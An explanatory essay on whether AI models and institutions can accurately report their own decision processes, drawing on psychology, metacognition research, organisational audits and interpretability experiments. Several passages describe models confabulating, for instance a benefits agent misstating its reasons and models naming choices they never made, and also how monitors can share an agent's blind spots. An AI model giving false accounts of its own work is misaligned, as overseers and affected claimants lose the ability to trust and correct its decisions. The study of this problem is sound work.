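# Can AI systems and institutions reliably report on their own decision processes?

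## What would count as a reliable report on one's own decisions?

A self-report is any statement that a system or an organisation makes about its own actions, reasons, internal states or confidence. Courts, hospitals and employers have long relied on such statements from people, and many now ask for them from AI systems, especially language models. These are programs that produce text, and companies and public offices increasingly allow them to act on their behalf. A language model will nearly always answer when asked why it did something, but its answer may have nothing to do with what happened inside the program. The organisations that build and use these systems also publish accounts of themselves, which may not reflect what happened inside the organisations either.

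In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI agent (a language model that can open files, query databases and send letters) to handle claims for housing support. One claimant's file holds three payslips, a tenancy agreement and an old note in which a caseworker wondered about undeclared work. The agent refuses the claim. She appeals, and the office must explain the refusal, so a member of staff asks the agent what happened. The agent writes that it read all three payslips, that her income was above the limit, and that it is 95% sure the refusal was right. The office copies this into its reply and adds that a member of staff checks every refusal.

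The agent's answer covers what it did, why it did it and how sure it is, and each part needs different evidence. A log of opened files can settle whether the agent read the payslips, but no log can settle why it refused. A single refusal is either right or wrong, so to check the 95% figure, the office would have to collect many refusals that carried it and count how many were correct. The office's statement about staff checks is also a self-report, and somebody would have to compare it with what the staff do.

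### Accuracy, completeness and causal dependence

Accuracy is the simplest test. If the log shows that the agent opened only two payslips, its statement about three is false.

A report can pass that test and still mislead by leaving things out. Suppose the claimant's income is over the limit on one way of counting and under it on another, and the old note led the agent to use the count that put her over. Everything the report says about her payslips may be true, but if it omits the note, she lacks the fact she most needs for her appeal. No report lists every influence on a decision, so whether it is complete depends on its purpose. For an appeal, a fair standard is that the report names whatever would have changed the outcome had it been different.

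Causal dependence is a stricter requirement, under which the report would have been different if the facts had been different. Suppose the payslips caused the refusal in one version of the case and the note caused it in another. If the agent writes the same paragraph about payslips both times, its report is accurate in the first version only by luck, because the actual reason played no part in producing the words. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of introspection, which also requires that outsiders lack the information.

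All of this requires ground truth, meaning what actually happened, established independently of the report being tested. When the report is about reasons, researchers usually have to create the ground truth by experiment. The office could run the same file a hundred times with the caseworker's note and a hundred times without it. Suppose the agent refuses 70 times with the note and 20 times without. The note then matters a great deal, and if the agent never mentions it when asked for reasons, its reports are incomplete. But the office still cannot tell which of the 70 refusals the note caused, since about 20 would have happened anyway. This gap between what holds for a group of decisions and what holds for a single one has been a problem in this field from the start.

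When a report can't be checked against ground truth, its believability is evidence that a system knows its reasons only if a system that doesn't know them would be less likely to give a believable report. If both kinds of system give believable accounts 95 times in 100, hearing one doesn't change the odds that the system knows its reasons. People, at least, can very easily give believable accounts of their decisions without knowing their reasons.

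### How well people explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment in a shop. Under the guise of a consumer survey, researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, so position had a large effect. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

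In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions that some of the pairs were meant to influence. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make them answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the rate of target answers from 10% to 20%. Students said they had named Tide because it is the best-known brand or because their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students the pairs had influenced by subtracting the number of target answers given by students who had not seen the pairs from the number given by those who had. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words, which means that for some words no one reported the influence, while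 for others far more students reported one than the pairs were estimated to have influenced.

Their explanation is that people asked for a reason judge which causes would plausibly lead to such a choice, using theories their culture supplies, rather than consulting a memory of the process. For example, the quality of the knit is a plausible reason for liking stockings, but their place on the table is not. On this view, reports are right when the true cause happens to be the plausible one, which will often be the case.

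An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, described in the same article, tested that prediction. Women read a job application in which the experimenters varied five details, such as the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. They then judged her and said how each detail had affected their judgments. Observers who had not read an application guessed how such details would affect someone's judgments. For intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' correlations were much lower for how much they liked the applicant (−0.31), her sympathy (0.14), and her flexibility (0.11), and the observers did about as badly.

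Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an informed outsider could have guessed, and later researchers have kept that standard. A person who meets it is usually said to have privileged access, which is information about one's own states that an observer could not infer from the inputs and outputs. The standard also applies to the benefits office, where a caseworker who has learned the rules can give an accurate reason for a refusal just by reciting them, and so can an agent with the rulebook in front of it.

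The 1977 evidence has weak points, several of which Nisbett and Wilson admitted. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also did not rule out that people could sometimes report such influences, for instance if they were coached or interrupted midway. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that a four-to-one preference across a group cannot establish what any particular shopper knew about her own choice.

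Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided that last objection. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The experimenter knew which face the participant had actually chosen in each individual decision, because the participant had pointed at it seconds earlier.

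Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when detections that emerged in later interviews are included. Mostly they explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped pictures found them no different from the others in confidence, detail or emotion. Some explanations were plainly false, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman attributed the choice to her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account produced without access to the real cause. Other explanations reflected the original choice, as when a participant praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a woman who was not smiling. The researchers named the effect choice blindness, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes it as widely replicated, including in consumer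 preferences and moral decisions.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, think that many people noticed the swaps and kept quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, with eight swaps each. They spoke up about 56% of the swaps, but correctly picked out 84% when the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs again. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had let pass. Of the ten who had never objected, nine said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. According to a report on the website of The Psychologist, Johansson had said that interviews after the original study confirmed the effect was real and did not come from a fear of speaking up. The later study's design was quite different. It used no sleight of hand, showed each picture for five seconds before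 asking for reasons, and swapped eight pictures per person instead of three, which gives people more chances to grow suspicious. Still, the 13% seems to overstate how blind people are.

Still, eight of those ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it was the wrong one, they were playing along rather than confabulating in the strict sense, but a listener would have heard the same fluent, false account. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers could expose such accounts only because they had an independent record of the choice.

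### Content and causes

Another reply is to accept the experimental results but dispute what they measure. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a great deal about the content of their minds, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend. They denied only that people observe the processes connecting these mental states. Their example was an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, but this does not explain how he had retrieved his uncle's surname.

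According to Šekrst and Geld, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who studied thinking aloud, held that a person's report of what they attended to during a task can be good data, but that researchers should put less trust in a person's justification of a decision because it requires further inference. Šekrst and Geld also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how well people did a task, while instructions to describe or explain their thinking were associated with changes in performance. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical argument that the stocking study asked shoppers for the causes of their decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the deciding itself.

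The strongest recent evidence that people can report accurately on their own decisions comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which describes five studies with 1,144 people in total. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine listed attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who were told only the design of the home studies had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

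Participants also passed the outsider test, as their reports were more accurate than those of observers who saw all their choices and earned more money for greater accuracy. Participants were less accurate about their method of deciding, such as whether they had considered only one attribute. Between 35% and 47% described their method fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

These results are compatible with the older ones. Morris and colleagues showed people the candidate reasons on a screen, and people could say which ones they had used. The shoppers had to name an influence that they would never have thought of as a reason. Someone contesting a decision often needs to know about that kind of influence. A caseworker could probably tell our claimant how much weight she gave to income and rent, but she might have no idea that the file's place in the afternoon pile had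 made her stricter.

### What a language model has to report from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. In each pass, the network takes the text so far and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. It then uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text before the next pass. Writing a letter of refusal takes several hundred passes.

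A network's intermediate results within a single pass exist only as activations. Šekrst and Geld describe one successful attempt to read them, in which researchers asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers traced a pattern of activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had therefore tested an explanation of the model's answer without asking the model for one. This took a great deal of human work for one short question, and the tracing relied on a second network, trained to imitate the first in a more readable form.

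Developers often have a model write out reasoning before its answer or action. Every later pass reads this text, called the chain of thought, so it can carry real intermediate results. It may leave things out, because each pass also does work that is never put into words. When the member of staff asks the benefits agent for its reasons after the refusal, she gets a post-hoc explanation, which is new text, produced by new passes, about a decision already made. Those passes can draw on stored activations from earlier in the same conversation, so the explanation could be based on how the agent actually made the decision, but the design does not guarantee this.

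Because of how a model is trained, its answer will sound right whether or not it is accurate. The model first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing, which includes many appeal letters, memoirs and meeting minutes in which people explain themselves. A network that predicts this writing well will have learned what a reason for refusing a benefit looks like. It can write "I refused because the income was above the limit" in the first person without any information about its own workings. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they draw on their culture's explanations, except that the model gets those explanations from its training data.

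The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the network to make highly rated outputs more likely. If the score depends on whether the final answer is correct, or on whether a reader finds the explanation helpful, it does not reward the model for describing its computation accurately. Developers would have to add that reward deliberately, and to do so they would need ground truth about the computation.

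An AI system may also report a choice it never made, a problem people may not have, at least in such a clear form. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. When the researchers later asked which option had been chosen, the answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same preceding text at the moment of the supposed choice, and therefore the same internal state, so no run can have contained a choice of its own. The models were able to keep a secret choice, since they gave an option about 99.9% of the probability when the researchers wrote it into the text and labelled it secret. In the first version they had no choice to retrieve, and once a model had named an option, its later explanations followed that option.

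When the office asks its agent "why did you refuse?", it may be asking two things. One is what in the file led to the refusal, which the office could find out by rerunning the case with pieces removed. The other is what consideration the agent had in mind at the time. If the agent wrote no reasoning before refusing, it may not have had a consideration that could be put into a sentence, but it will still state one when asked.

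## What would it mean for a system or an organisation to monitor its own thinking?

The benefits agent gave its reasons only after the refusal, when a member of staff asked. If the agent had detected earlier that it had opened only two of the three payslips, it could have opened the third before refusing, which might have changed the decision. Psychologists call this capacity metacognition. It consists of metacognitive monitoring, which is assessing one's own processing, and metacognitive control, which is using that assessment to change what one does.

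### Two levels

The standard model comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level, which updates the model. Control is the flow of instructions down to start, continue or stop the work. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking, which brings back no information, so control needs monitoring alongside it. Monitoring can exist without control, an arrangement they call "spylike".

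The relation is one-way because the object level has no model of the meta level. When two department heads tell each other about their departments, each learns about the other's, but neither is the meta level.

A student learning vocabulary decides how well she needs to know each word, judges how well she knows it now, and studies until the judgement reaches the target. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students had to study each item until they were sure of getting it right in a later test, but they then recalled only 49%. Their control worked, since they stopped when they felt ready, but they felt ready far too early. Nelson and Narens suspect that people sometimes judge from short-term memory, where the word is still fresh, and their preliminary results suggested that a short delay before judging helps. Each item had only one study period, and they accept that the result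 seems at odds with the fact that people routinely learn things properly.

Nisbett and Wilson stressed how distorted self-knowledge can be. Nelson and Narens agreed, but pointed out that people act on their self-knowledge even when it is distorted. They proposed studying introspection as an optician studies a telescope, measuring both what it shows correctly and how it distorts. On this view, a wrong self-report can still be useful evidence because it can explain what someone did. For example, a student may close her book because she wrongly believes she knows a word.

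### When more thinking is worth the cost

Computer scientists reached a similar division while working on a different problem. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so it has to choose which lines to examine and when to stop and move. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) calls the choice of move the object-level decision and the choice of what to compute the metalevel decision. The paper traces the idea to two researchers working separately in 1968, and then to Russell and Wefald, who developed it around 1990 and used it to control search in the board game Othello.

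Russell and Wefald gave each possible computation a value, which is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of computing. Looking one step ahead, this is:

value of computation = (expected worth of the best action after computing) − (worth of the best action now) − (cost of computing)

A program that follows the rule runs the computation with the highest value. According to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), it stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

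Suppose the benefits agent is about to refuse 1,000 similar claims, 200 of them from people who are entitled to the benefit. A wrong refusal costs £1,000 in hardship and appeals, and a wrong grant costs £500. Refusing everyone would cost £200,000, or £200 a claim. The agent could instead recalculate each income by another method, which costs £15 a claim, including the cost of the delay. This check flags 180 of the 200 entitled claimants and 80 of the 800 who are not entitled. If the agent grants the flagged claims and refuses the rest, it makes 20 wrong refusals and 80 wrong grants, which cost £60,000, or £60 a claim. The check therefore saves £140 a claim, or £125 after its own cost.

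If the agent is 95% sure of its refusals, the figure it gave the member of staff, it expects only 50 entitled claimants in 1,000. The check would flag 45 of them and 95 others. Granting those claims would prevent £45,000 of wrong refusals but cause £47,500 of wrong grants, so the agent would refuse them even after a flag. Because the check wouldn't change the decision, its value is minus £15. If the agent is really right only 80% of the time, its overconfidence has made it skip a check worth £125. So it matters whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

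Hay and colleagues show that the one-step rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. If the agent that really is right 95% of the time runs a second, equally accurate and independent check on the flagged claims, and grants only those flagged twice, it gains about £19 a claim after paying for all the checks. Russell and Wefald's full definition, given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), allows for this by counting what later computations could add. Hay and colleagues also prove that the best plan's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the 80% case, perfect information would save £200 a claim, so at £15 a check the average can't exceed about 13 checks.

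Designers still use this reasoning. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, weighing benefits against drawbacks to help decide when an agent should reason further, gather evidence or verify a result.

### The case for building it into AI

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, argue that the field should organise its work on generative AI around metacognition. They define metacognition functionally, as a system's use of information about its own states, outputs and course of action to manage what it generates next. The definition doesn't require consciousness or humanlike access to mental states. It covers four capacities. Self-monitoring tracks some condition of the system, such as its uncertainty, and self-evaluation determines what that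 condition means for the task. Self-control then changes the current course, for instance by looking for more evidence or declining to answer. Self-adaptation uses what was learned to change later behaviour.

Their main complaint is that existing research often stops at monitoring. A model states its confidence and researchers score it, but the score doesn't affect what happens next. The benefits agent's "95% sure" is one such statement of confidence. It would become metacognitive in their sense if the office sent every refusal with a confidence below, say, 90% to a caseworker. They also want benchmarks that test both how well a system performs and whether it can regulate its performance.

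Other failures, on their account, come from a mismatch between the purpose of the monitoring, the procedure that does it and the setting where people use it. An organisation may have an ethics checklist but no signal that would trigger it while the system is running. Or a system may produce a good warning that users misread or trust too much. In their worked example, an automated system has refused someone a loan. The system might correctly calculate that a higher income would have changed the result, but the applicant may have no way of earning more. A self-governing system would assess its advice before giving it, and then present, qualify, revise or withhold it, or pass it to someone else.

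This position paper reports no experiment. Its definition is also very broad, since the regulation may happen inside a model or be spread across tools, users and organisations. An agent could meet the definition while giving false accounts of its reasons, provided the information it used was good enough to guide the regulation.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) make a case for AI metacognition. They start from problems that no calculation can settle, because the values at stake conflict or the situation is unlike anything seen before. People handle these with rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect, but they also need metacognition to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and reject absurd results. For example, a leading cardiologist may need to decide whether to trust her own judgement or that of a junior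 colleague who knows the patient better. They argue that AI systems with these skills would be more robust, easier to explain, better at cooperating and safer.

Johnson and colleagues' argument about explanation matters most for self-reports, and they don't decide between two views of the mind. On the first view, people have conscious access to the strategies that guide them, so explanations come "for free" with metacognition because people just report what they observe. On the second, the mind has no hidden store of reasons, and people infer a story from what they did. Johnson and colleagues say such stories are often incorrect but still useful, partly because stating a reason constrains what a person does next. If the second view is right, better metacognition could make people's explanations more useful without making them more accurate.

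One of their training proposals carries the same risk. They suggest that developers could train models on how acceptable their explanations are, which would reward a plausible reason as much as a true one. They recognise a version of this problem, noting that a model's output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

### Decisions below, audit and board above

The two levels apply fairly easily to an organisation. In the benefits office, the caseworkers and the agent decide claims, and other people and records track how they decide them.

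| | A student revising | The benefits agent | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object level | Memorising words | Reading files and deciding claims | Staff and agent deciding claims |
| Model held above | How well she knows each word | What it has read and how likely it is to be wrong | Error rates, complaints, audit findings |
| Monitoring | Judging whether she would recall a word | Estimating its chance of error | Logs, internal audit, reviews after incidents |
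| Control | Studying longer or stopping | Rechecking, or passing the claim on | The board changes a rule or suspends the agent |

A log that nobody reads is not monitoring, because it doesn't change anyone's understanding of the work. An audit report that reaches the board but can't lead to any change is the "spylike" case.

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explains why senior managers usually have a limited picture of their organisation. They can't follow thousands of individual cases, so they rely on summary figures and step in when one goes outside its permitted range. The figures describe results and leave out most of how staff reached them. Staff who expect to be judged unfairly on these figures may withhold or doctor information. In Nelson and Narens's diagram, the object level has no model of the meta level, but staff in an organisation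 often know exactly what the auditors count.

Argyris and Donald Schön also distinguished a person's espoused theory, which they give when asked how they would act, from their theory-in-use, which actually governs what they do. *Chris Argyris*, an article on the website infed, gives the example of a practitioner who rushes out of the office, citing a client's crisis, when the real reason is boredom with the paperwork. The benefits office's espoused theory is that a member of staff checks every refusal. Its theory-in-use might be that staff approve the agent's letters in batches and open a file only if something looks odd. Someone who asks the office how it works will hear the espoused theory, possibly from people who believe it. Argyris and Schön add that each member has only a partial picture of the organisation, so perhaps no single person could describe the theory-in-use correctly.

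Argyris and Schön compare single-loop learning to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heating on and off but has no way to check whether 68 is the right temperature. Similarly, an organisation engaged in single-loop learning corrects errors but leaves its goals and policies alone. In double-loop learning, it questions the goals and policies too. Suppose an audit finds that staff skipped the check on 6% of the agent's claim refusals. Sending out reminders would be single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would involve asking whether a ten-second glance counts as a check, or whether the agent should be refusing claims at all.

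Argyris thinks that most information systems, quality controls and audits serve only single-loop learning. He describes a newspaper whose senior managers competed fiercely. Most of them believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial system would fix this. A year after the changes, some errors had gone, but the new system hid the more difficult ones. This is one case, told by the man who advised the managers. According to the infed article, Argyris and his associates also did most of the research on their own models of behaviour. Records of organisational failures are better evidence of how common the pattern is.

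### Blind spots, endless monitors and thermostats

A monitor that works like the thing it monitors may make the same mistakes. Argyris argued that quality-control units develop the same problems as the departments they check because both run on the same management theory. *Metacognition*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how individuals in a hurry take the ease of reaching an answer as a sign that it is right, even though it came easily because they had overlooked something.

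A check can lose most of its value if it shares a fault with the agent it checks. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 200 entitled claimants, suppose the agent wrongly refuses 150 of the 200 because it counts income incorrectly. If the check counts income the same way, it misses all 150, though it still catches 45 of the other 50 and raises 80 false alarms. The gain falls from £140 a claim to £5, which is less than the £15 the check costs. Watching the check operate would not reveal this, because it still runs on every claim and catches some errors.

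Whatever does the monitoring may also need to be monitored. Argyris describes this problem in companies, where managers have limits too and so need other managers to watch them. Ji and colleagues reply that a system can keep its monitoring within bounds by also regulating how it monitors, but this adds another level that could itself be wrong. The value of computation gives a rule for when to stop: add a level only while its benefit outweighs the resources it uses. Working that out exactly is often impractical. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that several basic versions of the problem are computationally hard. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning can even do worse than none, since the reasoner would have found the same solution alone with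 less computation. A moderate amount of metareasoning can do better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

An office can use a crude rule, such as rechecking every claim within £20 of the income limit, and then test it by having caseworkers work through the original documents for 50 randomly chosen refusals. This lets the office estimate how many errors the monitor misses without relying on the monitor's own output or adding another monitor above it. The caseworkers will also make some mistakes, but they don't rely on the agent's account of what the documents contain.

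Monitoring of this kind may not need a model of oneself at all. A thermostat corrects errors without one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a simple loop that compares the current state with the desired one, acts on any difference and tests again until none remains. The benefits office could write a short program that blocks a refusal letter whenever the agent has opened fewer payslips than the file contains. This program would have caught the mistake about the third payslip without any information about how the agent reasons.

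For errors that people can specify in advance, the objection seems right, and the short program costs less to run and is more dependable than a reflective agent. But it can't detect a refusal in which the agent read everything but relied on the caseworker's old note to choose which way of counting to use. Detecting this requires a model of how the agent got from the file to the refusal. Nelson and Narens relied on a similar argument from Conant and Ashby, who held in 1970 that a system needs a model of a process to steer it from one state to a chosen one. However, the model doesn't have to be inside the agent, and an outside monitor could build one by rerunning the case without the note.

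### When a separate monitor does better

A separate monitor is preferable when the evidence is available outside the system and the system's own check would probably repeat its mistakes, or when whoever did the work gains from a good result. The caseworker who approved the letters should not be the only person auditing the approvals, and an agent whose training rewarded reports of success should not be the only check on its own work. Johnson and colleagues list several designs for AI, including separate "auditor" modules trained to criticise a system's output and independently trained models that cross-examine it before anyone acts on the answer.

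A monitor needs more than a separate place on an organisation chart or in a software diagram. If the office gives a second copy of the same model the first agent's summary and asks whether the refusal looks right, the copy has only what the first agent included and probably counts income the same way. A better monitor would read the original file, calculate income by a method that somebody else wrote, and be able to stop the letter from being sent.

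Self-monitoring has an advantage over outside monitoring when the evidence exists only inside the system and doesn't last. A caseworker may remember that she hesitated over a claim, even if nothing in the file shows it. If an AI agent's activations briefly favoured granting the claim before it wrote the refusal, a log of the files it opened won't show that either. An outside monitor would have to read the activations, which is still laborious, or ask the agent and check whether its answer depends on those activations.

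## Can a language model explain afterwards how it reached an answer?

An outside monitor can read a model's activations or ask the model what it did, and in a few cases researchers have done both and compared the results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas example, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method people learn at school, writing that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers found a different method in its activations.

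### How Claude added 36 and 59

Raw activations are hard to read because each part of the network does many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore used the same imitation network as for the Dallas question. It has 30 million "features", each of which is inactive most of the time and often stands for something a person can name. To find out what the features for addition did, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. One was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and another when the total was near 92.

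They then worked backwards from the answer, calculating how much each feature had contributed to later ones. They found two broad, parallel paths. One estimated the size of the total, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "about 92". The other found only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

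This account described only the imitation, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it produced 91, so the account isn't exact. The researchers also repeated the tracing for the conversation in which they had asked for an explanation. They found the same features behind the 95, so Claude had not switched to the school method there.

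Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had no written instructions for how a neural network should add in a single pass, so it developed its own method during training.

This is one example, chosen because the tracing worked. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then they capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, the work takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words.

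Researchers also may not fully understand how models add. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, points out that most earlier studies left out sums that involve carrying. Dalton studied a different model, Olmo-3-7B, and could read the carried digits from its activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. But when Dalton took 64 pairs of sums and replaced some activations with those from a sum with the opposite carry, the model never gave the answer that the swap should have produced. A second method worked in at most 12.5% of cases. The activations contain the carried digits, but it's unclear whether the model uses them. Even if Claude's activations also contain some trace of a carried 1, its account of adding first the ones and then the tens doesn't fit two paths that run in parallel.

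### Skills learned without words

A single sum can't show how often such mismatches occur. In 2026, researchers taught new skills to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and then asked the models about those skills. They trained the models to answer straight away, with no written reasoning.

There were four tasks. The easiest was to put a list of numbers in increasing order. In the second, the model received two tables, one giving a number for each Greek letter and one giving a colour for each number, and had to name the colour for a pair of letters. To do this, it had to subtract the smaller letter's number from the larger and look up the difference in the second table, but the instructions didn't mention the subtraction. Both tables changed every time so that the model couldn't memorise answers. A model that reliably named the right colour had therefore almost certainly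 computed the difference somewhere. The third task was an invented board game in which a piece could capture only when it moved from certain squares, and the fourth was chess puzzles.

Both models improved at all four tasks, but their explanations of the board game and chess did not improve. When the researchers asked why they had made a move or what the rules were, the models typically made up explanations that contradicted the rules. They explained sorting better, although they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically. But they could see the sorted list when they explained it, so they could work out the rule from it.

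In a version of the table task that used addition instead of subtraction, the model often stated the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training. By Nisbett and Wilson's outsider standard, its correct reports were therefore no evidence of self-knowledge.

The researchers also let the models reason in writing about the board game and rewarded them for good moves. Both learned to play, but neither could state the rules. Before training, both had replied that they didn't know the game. Afterwards, gpt-oss-20b still gave that reply, while Llama made up rules.

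The models may have failed for reasons other than a lack of self-knowledge. Long training on chess moves damaged their ability to write coherently about chess at all. They had also learned their tasks narrowly and often did worse on slight variations, so they may not have been following any rule that could be put into words. One reader objected that larger models, or ones trained to reason, might do much better. The researchers agreed that more models should be tested, but noted that gpt-oss-20b is itself a reasoning model.

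### Reporting weights instead of rules

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained much better reports by asking for something simpler. They worked with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from OpenAI, and invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between flats. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had a weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. The character chose the option with the higher score:

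score = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + … + (weight 5 × attribute 5)

The researchers drew the weights at random, then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a small set of examples. These examples included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

They then had the models make new choices for each character and used these to estimate how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

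The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, and general knowledge about flats was no help in working out his preferences. The researchers checked this by asking the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, the same questions. Those models' answers correlated with the actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because the choices were never in the same conversation as the question.

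Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reports accounted for a little over half of the variation in the actual weights, up from between 25% and 30%. These correlations are not far below those for people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' studies.

The training also helped with new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is more useful in practice, because nobody sets a real system's preferences by hand. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model choosing a breakfast cereal as Jean Valjean, for example, probably uses common-sense preferences that another model might guess.

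Even when the weights are random, a model could report them without introspection. While learning to choose as Macbeth would, it might also have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and could later recall that fact without examining any decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their fine-tuning may have taught the model to report the weights without any "looking inward". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe the two possible explanations as stored self-knowledge and real-time monitoring.

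Knowing one's general habits is not enough to explain a decision that is out of character. A caseworker who knows that she is strict about income can say so without remembering any particular claim, and she will usually be right. But if an old note tipped one decision, her general knowledge of herself won't reveal it. To tell whether a model's report draws on this kind of general knowledge or on access to the particular decision, researchers would have to change what drives a single decision, for instance by inserting a concept directly into the model's activations, and see whether the report changes too.

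The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models a list of attributes and asked for five numbers, while the models that played the board game had to come up with the rule themselves. Morris and colleagues' participants were likewise better at reporting their weights than at describing their method.

### Predicting the next decision

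In both experiments, the researchers had some ground truth because they had trained the behaviour into the models. An office checking an ordinary refusal doesn't have this, but it can test whether the agent's explanation helps somebody predict what the agent would do with a slightly different claim. If the agent refused because of income, its explanation should help a reader predict what the agent would do if the income were below the limit. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds.

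The prediction should concern a new case, because an explanation can give away the answer it is meant to explain. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) used 200 endgame puzzles to test whether a reader could recover a model's chess move from its explanation. The move was easy to recover, but much harder once Parfenova removed explicit hints about it, because most of the information the explanations seemed to contain was the answer repeated.

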